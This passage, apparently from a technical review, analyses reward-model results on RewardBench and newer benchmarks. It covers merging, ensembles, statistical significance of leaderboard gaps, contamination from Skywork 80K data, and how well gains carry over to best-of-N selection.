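| Merged with MetaMath-7B | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH-7B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 40.5 |

Merging raises best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 points, so the merged model is better at judging mathematics, but the gains on RewardBench are two to three times as large. The difference is greater with a Mistral backbone, where the RewardBench mathematics score rose from 55.0 to 85.0 while best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 44.2 to 46.6. The formatting flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs may explain some of this difference, because a mathematics model is probably familiar with both answer formats.

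The two kinds of merging have different purposes. INF averaged two models trained for the same task, which mostly removes errors they do not share. Lin and colleagues added an ability that the reward model lacked, though its Chat Hard score fell slightly. Both kinds require models with the same architecture and a common pretrained ancestor. The merge by Park and colleagues, who combined FsfairX with a version of it trained on OffsetBias, has elements of both.

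### Combining scores from different backbones

The parameters of models built on Llama, Gemma and InternLM do not correspond, so only the models' scores can be combined. These scores are on different scales, so a simple average would give the most influence to the model with the widest range. Winata and colleagues therefore cut off extreme scores, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and sum them with a separate weight for each model.

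They found the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to predict which setting is worth trying next. They tried 105 settings on about 125,000 preference pairs, two thirds of them from Skywork 80K and the rest from older preference test sets. The final setting used six models: the Skywork and URM models with a Llama-3.1-8B backbone, two versions of GRM, and InternLM's reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters.

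| Model | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM, Llama-3.1-8B (best single component) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 99.2 | 69.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Equal weights | 92.5 | 98.3 | 83.1 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| MetaMetrics-RM, learned weights | 93.5 | 98.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 98.2 |

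The public leaderboard lists MetaMetrics-RM at 93.4. Equal weighting gave a lower score than the best component alone, so combining models does not guarantee improvement. With learned weights, the ensemble scored 0.6 points above URM overall. It gained 3.4 points on Chat, where InternLM's model is strong, and lost 2.0 on Chat Hard, where that model is weak. A more flexible method based on decision trees made the opposite trade, with 89.7 on Chat Hard but 94.0 on Reasoning, and matched URM's overall score of 92.9.

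The search may have given some components too much weight. The Skywork model had been trained on the Skywork pairs used to help set the weights, so its accuracy on them was probably higher than it would be on new data. Weights set using pairs that no component was trained on would be more reliable.

The six components of Winata and colleagues' ensemble have about 35 billion parameters in total, more than the Gemma-based Skywork model, which scores 93.8 on its own. Winata and colleagues present the ensemble as efficient because each component fits on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory and all six can run in parallel, but a developer would still have to run all six on every answer during reinforcement learning. A weight average like INF-ORM takes no more compute to run than one of the models it averages.

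## Why leaderboard ranks cannot separate the causes

INF-ORM beat the runner-up by 0.8 points, but it used a different backbone, head and loss, as well as extra labels and model merging, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Comparisons between other leading entries rarely isolate a single cause much better.

### The top ten in December 2024

INF published the ranking below alongside its model, after running the official RewardBench script on its own machines. The other columns come from the developers' descriptions. BT stands for the Bradley-Terry loss.

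| Rank | Model | Backbone | Preference data | Head or output | Loss | Merging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 70B | Skywork 80K v0.2, graded by GPT-4o | Two layers | Scaled BT | Average of two runs | 95.1 |
| 2 | Skywork v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | Skywork 80K v0.2 | Linear | BT | None | 94.3 |
| 3 | Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons | Linear | Regression, then scaled BT | Extrapolation from two stages | 94.1 |
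| 4 | Skywork v0.1 | Gemma 2 27B | Skywork 80K v0.1 | Linear | BT | None | 93.8 |
| 5 | TextEval | Llama 3.1 70B | Not disclosed | Generative | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 93.5 |
| 6 | MetaMetrics-RM | Six reward models | Various, including Skywork 80K | Various | Various | Weighted sum of scores | 93.4 |
| 7 | Skywork-Critic | Llama 3.1 70B | Skywork 80K sources, in-house and synthetic data | Generative | Instruction tuning | None reported | 93.3 |
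| 8 | Skywork v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork 80K v0.2 | Linear | BT | None | 93.1 |
| 9 | QRM | Llama 3.1 8B | Ratings and preference pairs | Quantiles, gating | Quantile, then BT | None reported | 93.1 |
| 10 | URM | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork 80K v0.1, HelpSteer2 | Distributions, gating | Regression, then BT | None reported | 92.9 |

The entry for TextEval's data comes from NVIDIA. The QRM row is based on the assumption that the Llama 3.1 version follows the method Dorka described for Llama 3.

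Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten entries, only two come close to isolating one factor. The two Gemma models share a backbone, head and loss, and the one trained on v0.2 scores 0.5 points higher than the one trained on v0.1. The two v0.2 models differ only in backbone and learning rate, and Gemma scores 1.2 points higher than Llama. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the v0.1 versions of these models as baselines and describes them as differing "primarily in backbone scale", although they also belong to different model families.

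QRM and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model tie at 93.1, but QRM was trained on ratings as well as preference pairs, so the tie does not prove that QRM's head had no effect.

The comparisons readers most want to make involve several differences at once. INF-ORM and Nemotron-70B have the same backbone but different preference data, heads, training stages and merging methods. INF-ORM and the second-place Gemma model share nearly all their preference pairs but differ in almost everything else. Skywork-Critic has the same backbone as INF-ORM and overlapping data, but it generates a written verdict instead of a score.

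INF-ORM leads the ten models only in Reasoning. MetaMetrics-RM has the best Chat score (98.3), the older Gemma model has the best Chat Hard score (91.4), and Nemotron-70B has the best Safety score (95.1). Weighting the categories differently could therefore change the order of the same models.

### Shared ancestry

At least seven of the ten entries depend on Skywork 80K. INF-ORM and the three plain Skywork models were trained on it, and Skywork-Critic used the same sources. URM started from a finished Skywork model, and MetaMetrics-RM includes both that model and URM among its components. Nemotron-70B also shares some data with them, because it used HelpSteer2, which supplies 9% of Skywork 80K.

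Liu and colleagues (2025) report that 16 of the top 20 leaderboard entries use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or train on very similar data. They take this as a sign of "stagnant progress" in open reward models since September 2024.

Related entries cannot independently confirm that a recipe works. If Skywork 80K happens to suit RewardBench, for instance because the OffsetBias pairs resemble the questions in Chat Hard, every model derived from it gains the same advantage. The seven high ranks would then all reflect that one property of the dataset.

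A backbone's popularity similarly affects how often it appears among the top ranks. Ahrabian and colleagues counted many Llama 3 backbones in the top 30 of a leaderboard with more than 150 entries. If half of all submissions used Llama 3, we would expect it to make up half of the top 30 even if the backbone made no difference.

The leaderboard leaves out combinations that nobody submitted. The three backbones in the table, two datasets (Skywork 80K or HelpSteer2), two heads (linear or two-layer), two losses (plain or scaled), and the choice of whether to merge give 48 possible recipes. The top ten contains at most four of them, and some of the others may be better than INF-ORM's.

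Failed experiments are also missing from the leaderboard. Developers add a model to RewardBench by opening an issue on GitHub, according to the copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. A developer whose new head or loss function made no difference has little reason to submit the model.

### Sampling error

RewardBench's 2,985 pairs are a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked, and another sample would give slightly different scores. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is

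SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The category sizes, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the original RewardBench paper, list subset by subset, give these values for INF-ORM:

| Category | Pairs | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 96.6 | 0.96 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 91.0 | 1.34 |
| Safety | 740 | 93.6 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 99.1 | 0.25 |

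The overall score is the mean of the four, so its standard error is

¼ × √(0.96² + 1.34² + 0.90² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.47

A 95% confidence interval for INF-ORM's score runs from about 94.2 to 96.0. Chat Hard contributes half of the variance because it is small and difficult.

The calculation weights all 1,431 Reasoning pairs equally, although the benchmark gives its 447 mathematics pairs as much total weight as its 984 code pairs. This approximation changes the result little, since the overall standard error would rise only to 0.48 even if every Reasoning error were in mathematics. The code pairs are also not fully independent, because they repeat the same 164 tasks in six programming languages, but INF-ORM makes so few errors on them that this hardly matters.

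The second-place model has a standard error of 0.50. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.47² + 0.50²), or 0.69. The gap of 0.8 is only 1.2 times that, well below the usual threshold of about 2. From second to tenth place, adjacent models are at most 0.3 points apart.

### Why the comparison should be paired

The two models answered the same questions, however, so the calculation above may overstate the error. A pair that both models get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the gap. A paired test looks only at the pairs on which they disagree. If only the first model is right on b pairs in a category, and only the second on c pairs, then

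gap = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

On Chat Hard, INF-ORM got 41 pairs wrong and the Gemma model got 46 wrong, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. If the Gemma model missed all 41 of INF-ORM's pairs and 5 more, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 points. If the models had no errors in common, it is 2.0 points. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so they don't show which standard error applies.

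Applying the same calculation to all four categories gives the following results for the overall gap of 0.8 points:

| Share of INF-ORM's errors that the Gemma model also makes | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Half | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| All | 0.19 | 4.3 |

INF-ORM's lead is statistically significant only if the runner-up also makes about three quarters of INF-ORM's errors. The two models could share that many because they trained on nearly the same preference pairs, but their category scores don't show how many they share.

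Some of the answer-by-answer results that could settle the question are public. Lambert and colleagues released the scores behind their evaluations, and the RewardBench software can combine the saved results of listed models to simulate an ensemble. INF's model page has only category scores, but anyone with enough computing power can download both models and run the official script, which has an option to publish every score. For RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, a public collection has results for each of 1,824 items from 188 models and other test subjects, so paired tests should be routine there.

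### Training runs and chosen checkpoints

A paired test can show that one finished model is better than another on this kind of question, but not that its recipe is better, because training the same recipe with a different random start would produce a slightly different model.

Few developers report this variation. Lou and colleagues give a spread of 0.1 to 0.4 points for their URM variants, presumably across repeated runs. Those runs began from an already trained reward model and made one pass over HelpSteer2, so recipes that start with a random head may vary more. Suppose that repeated runs of both leading recipes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that the two models share half their errors. The standard error of the gap between recipes is then

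√(0.52² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67

and INF-ORM's lead is again only 1.2 standard errors.

Testing the same model twice can also give different results. ArmoRM has a RewardBench score of 90.8 in the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues but 90.4 in the URM paper, and nearly all of the difference is in Safety. Skywork AI warns in *Skywork Reward Model Series*, the page for its Gemma model, that the software's default way of computing attention may contain bugs that significantly degrade the model's performance. A user who misses that warning could attribute a low score to the recipe when the software caused it.

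Developers raise their scores further when they test several checkpoints on RewardBench and report the best. If the checkpoints' scores differed only by independent random errors, the best of 4 would score about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, and the best of 12 about 1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, selection alone would add about 0.3 points with 4 checkpoints and 0.5 with 12. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make similar errors, so the real gain is probably smaller. Nemotron-70B's developers had as many as 12 candidates per training method. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints on separate validation data.

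The benchmark may have influenced the choice of training data too. The Skywork paper mentions an internal validation set for the safety filter, but the model page reports that the filter improved Safety while preserving performance on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. These are RewardBench's four categories, which suggests but does not prove that Liu and colleagues checked RewardBench scores while selecting pairs. Many developers probably do the same, and a gain found this way partly reflects how well the data fit the test.

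### Benchmark prompts in the training data

Some of the training data also contained RewardBench prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 (natolambert) traced most of the overlap to Magpie Ultra, the part of Skywork 80K with prompts generated by Llama 3.1 405B. One match is a long prompt for a personality game like "20 Questions", which a model is unlikely to have reproduced by chance. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts, several of which also appear in popular public datasets.

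A reward model's Llama 3.1 backbone may already have been trained on the benchmark prompts. If so, removing those prompts from the preference pairs does not remove all of the exposure.

Lambert's script flags a training prompt if it shares a sequence of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Liu and colleagues ran it on several datasets:

| Dataset | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
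|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

Version 0.2 of the Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K dataset, the decontaminated version, omits 4,957 pairs that were in v0.1, all from Magpie Ultra. This removed 92% of the training prompts that matched RewardBench prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only a third. Up to 15% of the benchmark still overlaps with v0.2.

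Not every match means a model has seen a test question. Two prompts may share only a stock phrase. By default, the script ignores single-character words, so two mathematics problems can match even if their one-digit numbers differ. It also searches each source separately, so it may count a RewardBench prompt twice.

Most of the matches are in Reasoning. In Lambert's breakdown for v0.1, 233 are in mathematics and 297 are in code, together 79% of the total. The other three categories have 37 to 65 each.

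A matching prompt exposes less of the test than a leaked test pair would. The answers in Magpie Ultra came from Llama and their labels from ArmoRM, so training on them gives a reward model the question but not RewardBench's chosen and rejected answers. The number of matches also does not predict scores. Preference 700K has almost three times as many matches as Skywork 80K v0.1, yet the Llama model trained on it scores 5.6 points lower.

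### Higher scores after decontamination

Liu and colleagues retrained both backbones on v0.2 and found that the scores went up:

| Change from v0.1 to v0.2 | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. This could be true, because ArmoRM decided which answer in each pair was better, and it performed poorly on difficult questions. But there is little evidence for this explanation. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the removed prompts and the rest, and they left a closer study of the answers for later work. When they also removed the remaining matches, the scores hardly changed.

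The increase may also be due to chance. It is about the size of the sampling error, and there is only one run per dataset and backbone. Only Safety and Reasoning improved in both models. For the v0.2 models, Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop training. They do not say whether they did so for v0.1, so the stopping rule is another possible cause.

A simple control would be to remove 4,957 random Magpie Ultra pairs instead and retrain several times. If the scores rose just as much, there would be no reason to think the matching pairs were unusually bad. Comparing the v0.1 and v0.2 models on matching and non-matching test prompts would show whether contamination had helped on the matching ones. The overall increase cannot rule out such a benefit, because a larger gain from better data could hide a small benefit from familiar prompts.

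### What word matching misses

Checks for contamination depend on what a developer looks for. Skywork AI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*, published in September 2024, reports a "thorough verification" that the training data contained no RewardBench test information, and refers readers to Skywork 80K v0.1 for details of that data.

In the 2025 blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang, the first author of *HelpSteer2*, discusses the limits of word matching. A language model can easily paraphrase a test question so that no long sequence of words matches the original. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." instead of "A)", can have the same effect.

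Wang therefore looked for overfitting in the models' behaviour. The prompts for JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction for the chatbot to repeat its answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters. This does not affect which answer is correct.

| Skywork model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
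| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, 26M pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 26M pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 40M variant | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |

The 40M variant, the experimental model from 2025, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels swapped. It lost 21 questions, while the others lost 7 to 9, and it fell below the version trained on 26 million pairs. Its advantage on these questions therefore seems to depend on their format. Wang calls the test imperfect and says overfitting is possible but not proven. Without the training data, nobody outside Skywork can check whether it contains benchmark questions or something similar.

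Ai2 added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have been trained on the contaminated Skywork data. Wang points out that such a flag gives developers a reason to keep their data secret, and proposes labelling every model by how open its data and weights are. Private test questions would be a stronger safeguard. Of the benchmarks Malik and colleagues compare, only RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE use previously unseen prompts.

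### The unreleased Skywork models

Liu and colleagues chose not to release the highest-scoring models in their 2024 Skywork paper. After publishing the first models, they inspected the 80,000 pairs by hand and filtered them again with several language models, which left 66,000. They then added 20,000 carefully selected Magpie pairs that the original curation had discarded.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
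|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| Refined 66,000 pairs | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| With 20,000 more Magpie pairs | 95.5 | 96.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter model in the last row scores 0.4 points above INF-ORM, whose backbone is almost nine times as large. On RewardBench, reselecting the data raised the score by more than the combined effect of all the differences between INF-ORM and the second-place Gemma model.

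These gains are too large to be sampling error. The Gemma model's 1.7-point lead over INF-ORM is more than twice the standard error, even without a paired test. But this only means that the model would probably also do well on other questions built the same way. Liu and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether the scores reflect overfitting or a better reward signal for RLHF, and they wanted to test the models in chatbot training before drawing a conclusion.

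A dataset can raise a reward model's accuracy on the public RewardBench leaderboard by improving how well the model judges answers, or by matching the habits of the people and models that labelled the test. A higher score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Some published experiments vary the data and backbone together, but none of those in this comparison also varies the head and merging. The smallest experiment that covers all four factors and their interactions needs 16 training runs. It has two options for each of three factors:

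- Data: Skywork 80K v0.2, or a random sample of the same size from Preference 700K, both without prompts that match the test.
- Backbone: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which differ in size but not in family.
- Head: one linear layer or INF's two layers.

These options form eight combinations. Training each combination twice, with the pairs in a different random order each time, gives 16 models. Averaging the parameters of the two models in each combination gives eight merged models without further training. Both runs of a combination should start with the same random head so that the heads can be averaged. All runs use the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the same number of updates.

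Each of the first three effects is the mean score of eight models minus that of the other eight. For merging, each merged model's score is compared with the average of the two models it came from. If repeated runs have a standard deviation σ, then N runs give these standard errors from training variation:

- For a main effect, such as the average benefit of the larger backbone: 2σ / √N
- For an interaction, such as how much more the larger backbone helps with one dataset than the other: 4σ / √N

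If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 0.3 points, 16 runs give a standard error of 0.15 points for a main effect and 0.30 for an interaction. The experiment would usually detect a main effect of about 0.4 points but could miss an interaction smaller than 0.8. Four runs per combination, or 32 in total, would lower the threshold for interactions to about 0.6.

All eight combinations are needed. Four carefully chosen ones can estimate the three main effects only if the factors do not influence each other, but the earlier experiments found that how much a larger backbone helps depends on the data. Testing the scaled loss as well would double the number of runs and require preference grades for the second dataset.

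The researchers would also have to tune the learning rate for each backbone and dataset, which takes extra short runs. They should tune it on validation pairs unrelated to RewardBench, fix the stopping rule in advance and test each final model once. Saving the result for every prompt would allow paired comparisons. More training runs cannot remove the error from having only 2,985 test pairs, so the researchers should also test the models on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new.

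## Which gains hold on other benchmarks and in training

A change that makes a reward model better at judging answers in general should raise its accuracy on tests other than RewardBench and help developers train better chatbots. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues ran the leading models of 2024 on the original RewardBench and on six newer benchmarks. The last column below shows each model's mean score on the six newer benchmarks.

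| Model | Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | 84.7 | 62.9 | 64.6 |
| FsfairX with OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Skywork v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 73.1 | 66.4 |
| Skywork v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| URM | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 73.9 | 66.1 |
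| QRM | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 70.7 | 65.5 |
| Skywork v0.1 | Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
| Skywork v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM | Gemma 2 27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 60.1 |
| LDL-Reward | Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 67.8 |
| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |

Ten of these models score above 92 on RewardBench, and their six-benchmark averages range from 60.1 to 70.2. FsfairX, at 84.7 on RewardBench, beats one of the ten on the newer benchmarks and comes within two points of five others. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern across 31 open models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

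Small gaps in the last column mean little. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its standard error is between 2.5 and 3 points, which alone makes the six-benchmark average uncertain by almost half a point. Zhilin Wang points out that Liu and colleagues weighted JudgeBench's four subjects equally, while the official score weights every pair equally. Their JudgeBench figures are therefore not exactly comparable with those on JudgeBench's leaderboard.

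### The gain from Skywork 80K

FsfairX learned from Preference 700K, so comparing it with the Skywork models shows roughly how far the advantage of the smaller dataset carries over. On RewardBench, the v0.2 model with a Llama backbone leads by 8.4 points. On the six newer benchmarks it leads by 0.5. The table gives each model's difference from FsfairX:

| Benchmark | FsfairX | With OffsetBias | Skywork v0.1, Llama | Skywork v0.2, Llama |
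|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | +4.3 | +7.8 | +8.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | +1.9 | +10.2 | +8.9 |
| PPE Preference | 63.1 | −3.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | +3.0 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| RMB | 70.2 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −5.8 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | +3.6 | +2.1 | +3.0 |

The 5.8-point drop on RM-Bench looks like a mistake. Liu and colleagues list the v0.2 model at 70.5 on the benchmark's Easy level, where style favours the correct answer, and at 74.2 on the Normal level. Every other model in their list scores higher on Easy than on Normal. Wu and colleagues give the same model an RM-Bench score of 72.1. With that score, its six-benchmark average would be 66.4, the same as v0.1's and 1.7 points above FsfairX's.

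The backbones also differ, since FsfairX uses Llama 3 and the Skywork models use Llama 3.1. A newer run by Liu and colleagues helps address this difference. They trained their own unnamed backbone on Preference 700K alone, and it averaged 65.9 on the six benchmarks, again within a point of both Skywork models.

Almost all of the remaining lead comes from RewardBench 2. Averaged over the five other new benchmarks, v0.1 is 0.1 points ahead of FsfairX, and v0.2 is 0.3 points ahead when the higher RM-Bench score is used. Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are new, but Malik and colleagues modeled its Focus domain on LLMBar, the main source of Chat Hard in the original RewardBench. Skywork v0.2 beats ArmoRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench 2, and over 90% of that gap comes from Focus and Safety, the two domains closest to the original benchmark. On Math, ArmoRM is 6 points ahead.

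Adding OffsetBias to FsfairX raised accuracy on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, which have objectively correct answers, but lowered it on PPE Preference and especially RMB, which measure agreement with a human or machine judge. Park and colleagues had warned that their pairs might create the opposite bias, and the 12-point drop on RMB fits that warning.

The 26 million curated pairs had the reverse effect, raising accuracy less on RewardBench than on other benchmarks. The newer model, which has the same Llama backbone, head and loss as Skywork v0.2, scores 3.3 points higher than v0.2 on RewardBench and at least 12 points higher on each of the six other benchmarks, where it averages 84.0.

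Wang finds gains this broad suspicious, partly because scores on PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 hardly correlate across the models in the Skywork study (0.03). The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those models were trained on similar data and scored within a few points of each other on PPE Preference, which left little variation to correlate. A much broader dataset could still raise both scores, but the doubts about overfitting remain while the data is unreleased.

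### Heads, backbones and INF-ORM

ArmoRM uses FsfairX's frozen backbone with a more elaborate head trained on additional data. It leads FsfairX by 5.7 points on RewardBench, but the gain credited to its head and data does not carry over to the six-benchmark average, where ArmoRM trails by 1.1 points. It scores lower on five of the six benchmarks, with the largest gap on RMB (5.6 points).

The QRM model with a Gemma backbone is the most extreme case. It scores slightly higher than the plain Skywork model with the same backbone on both versions of RewardBench, yet it averages 60.1 against Skywork's 67.4. It agrees with 52.3% of human votes on PPE Preference, where guessing would give 50%, and is 16 points behind Skywork on RMB. The quantile head is unlikely to be the sole cause, since QRM with a Llama backbone averages 65.5, about the same as plain Skywork. The cause could be how Dorka trained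 the Gemma version or a fault in how the evaluation software ran it. Skywork AI had warned of such a fault for Gemma models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to the loss or the model brought no consistent gain for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma series, because the plain v0.2 model has the best overall average. They caution against extending this finding beyond that series or to all modifications. Their wording is a little strong even for that series, since LDL-Reward trails the plain model by only 0.2 points on the seven-benchmark average and 0.4 on the six-benchmark average, which is well within sampling error. The results show no visible benefit from LDL-Reward and real harm only from QRM.

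Replacing Llama 8B with Gemma 27B raised the six-benchmark average by 0.2 points with v0.1 of the data. With v0.2 the gain was 2.3 points, or about one point if the low RM-Bench score is a mistake. *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, allows a comparison within one family. For *Patterning in Practice* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork 80K v0.2 and compared it with the 27-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench:

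| Backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |

Tripling the backbone's size added 0.7 points on average and nothing on the Hard level, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Both models score below chance on that level. Because the larger model did no better there, the preference for style probably comes from the training pairs. The Llama model trained on the 26 million curated pairs scores 86.5 on the Hard level.

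INF-ORM is the clearest exception among the 2024 models. Its lead over the plain Gemma model grows from 0.8 points on RewardBench to 2.8 on the six-benchmark average, and it is ahead on all six. Nearly half of this average lead comes from RM-Bench, where published scores for INF-ORM vary. Using Wu and colleagues' RM-Bench scores for both models reduces the average lead to about 2.1 points. INF-ORM also beats Nemotron-70B, which has the same 70-billion-parameter backbone, by 2.4 points, so size does not fully explain its performance. Like RewardBench, the newer benchmarks do not isolate the effects of the other differences between INF-ORM and Nemotron-70B.

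### RewardBench 2 in 2026

When Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had the highest score on their list, 77.2. The best open reward models were just behind it. Two newer kinds of open model have since scored higher. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and *Skill-RM*, a comparison from June 2026.

| Model | Backbone | How it judges | RewardBench 2 |
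|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 40M variant | Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 84.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | Qwen3 32B | Written criteria | 82.3 |
| LMUnit | Qwen2.5 72B | Written criteria | 82.1 |
| LMUnit | Llama 3.1 70B | Written criteria | 80.5 |
| Skywork-V2 | Qwen3 8B | Single score | 78.2 |
| QRM | Gemma 2 27B | Single score, quantile head | 76.7 |
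| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 70B | Single score, two-layer head | 76.5 |

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (May 2026) describes a hybrid reward that combines criteria written for each prompt, a language model's overall judgement, and small programs that check constraints. The paper reports that this reward outscores the main Skywork-V2 Llama model and the larger LMUnit on RewardBench 2.

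The top six entries in the table all use Llama or Qwen backbones, which vary in size from 8 to 72 billion parameters, and none has a specialised scoring head. The Skywork-V2 models combine a plain linear head and standard Bradley-Terry loss with very large curated data. Auto-Rubric and LMUnit focus largely on specifying what a good answer must do, and use a large language model to check it. In both approaches, the developers made the definition of a good answer more precise, either in the training labels or in the criteria.

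Written criteria help most with exact instructions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a method that learns such criteria with Skywork's scalar model on three reward benchmarks. The scalar model has the higher average (90.3 against 87.2) and is far ahead on the Safety domain of RewardBench 2 (96.7 against 72.4). But on Precise Instruction Following, the criteria method scores 81.9 and the scalar model 64.1. The earlier reward models with a single-score head that Liu and colleagues list all score below 50 in this domain. If an answer must avoid the letter "u", a judge with that rule as a separate criterion can check it directly, while a scalar model has to detect the violation in a single pass over the whole answer.

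High scores on seven benchmarks do not guarantee accuracy on a new kind of question. In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the Skywork-V2 Llama model on 291 comparisons in which chatbot answers could draw on stored memories about the user. The model's choices matched people's 52.9% of the time. Always picking the answer written without memories would have scored 55.0%. The standard error is about 3 points, so neither figure is clearly different from guessing.

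The reward model erred toward answers that used memories, choosing them in 81.1% of cases, while people preferred them in 45.0%. When the researchers removed the memories from its input, it chose those answers only 19.6% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 58.8%. It had apparently learned to reward answers that match information in the prompt, whether or not the user would want that information brought up.

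### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model, and benchmark scores predict its results well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, covering mathematics, code, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. Across the models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on the seven tests.

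The correlation of 0.87 means that differences in RewardBench 2 scores account for about three quarters of the variation in best-of-16 results. Factuality was the most predictive domain. The Math domain predicted results in both mathematics and coding, while Focus and Ties were less informative, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills directly. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, so the ranking is less useful than 0.87 suggests to a developer choosing between two models a point apart.

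The close match makes sense because the two tasks are so alike. The model picks one answer out of four in RewardBench 2 and one out of sixteen in best-of-16, and its scores don't change the answers in either task. More candidates give a reward model more chances to overrate a bad answer, so a flawed model can do worse as the number of candidates (N) grows. Liu and colleagues checked for this on PPE Correctness, which, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), has 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts. The Skywork-V2 models kept improving as N increased on all five tasks, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter version on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

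On RMB's best-of-N questions, the older Skywork models score 58.7 with the Llama backbone and 61.5 with Gemma. The newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 82.5. Even the smallest model in the new series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 68.8.

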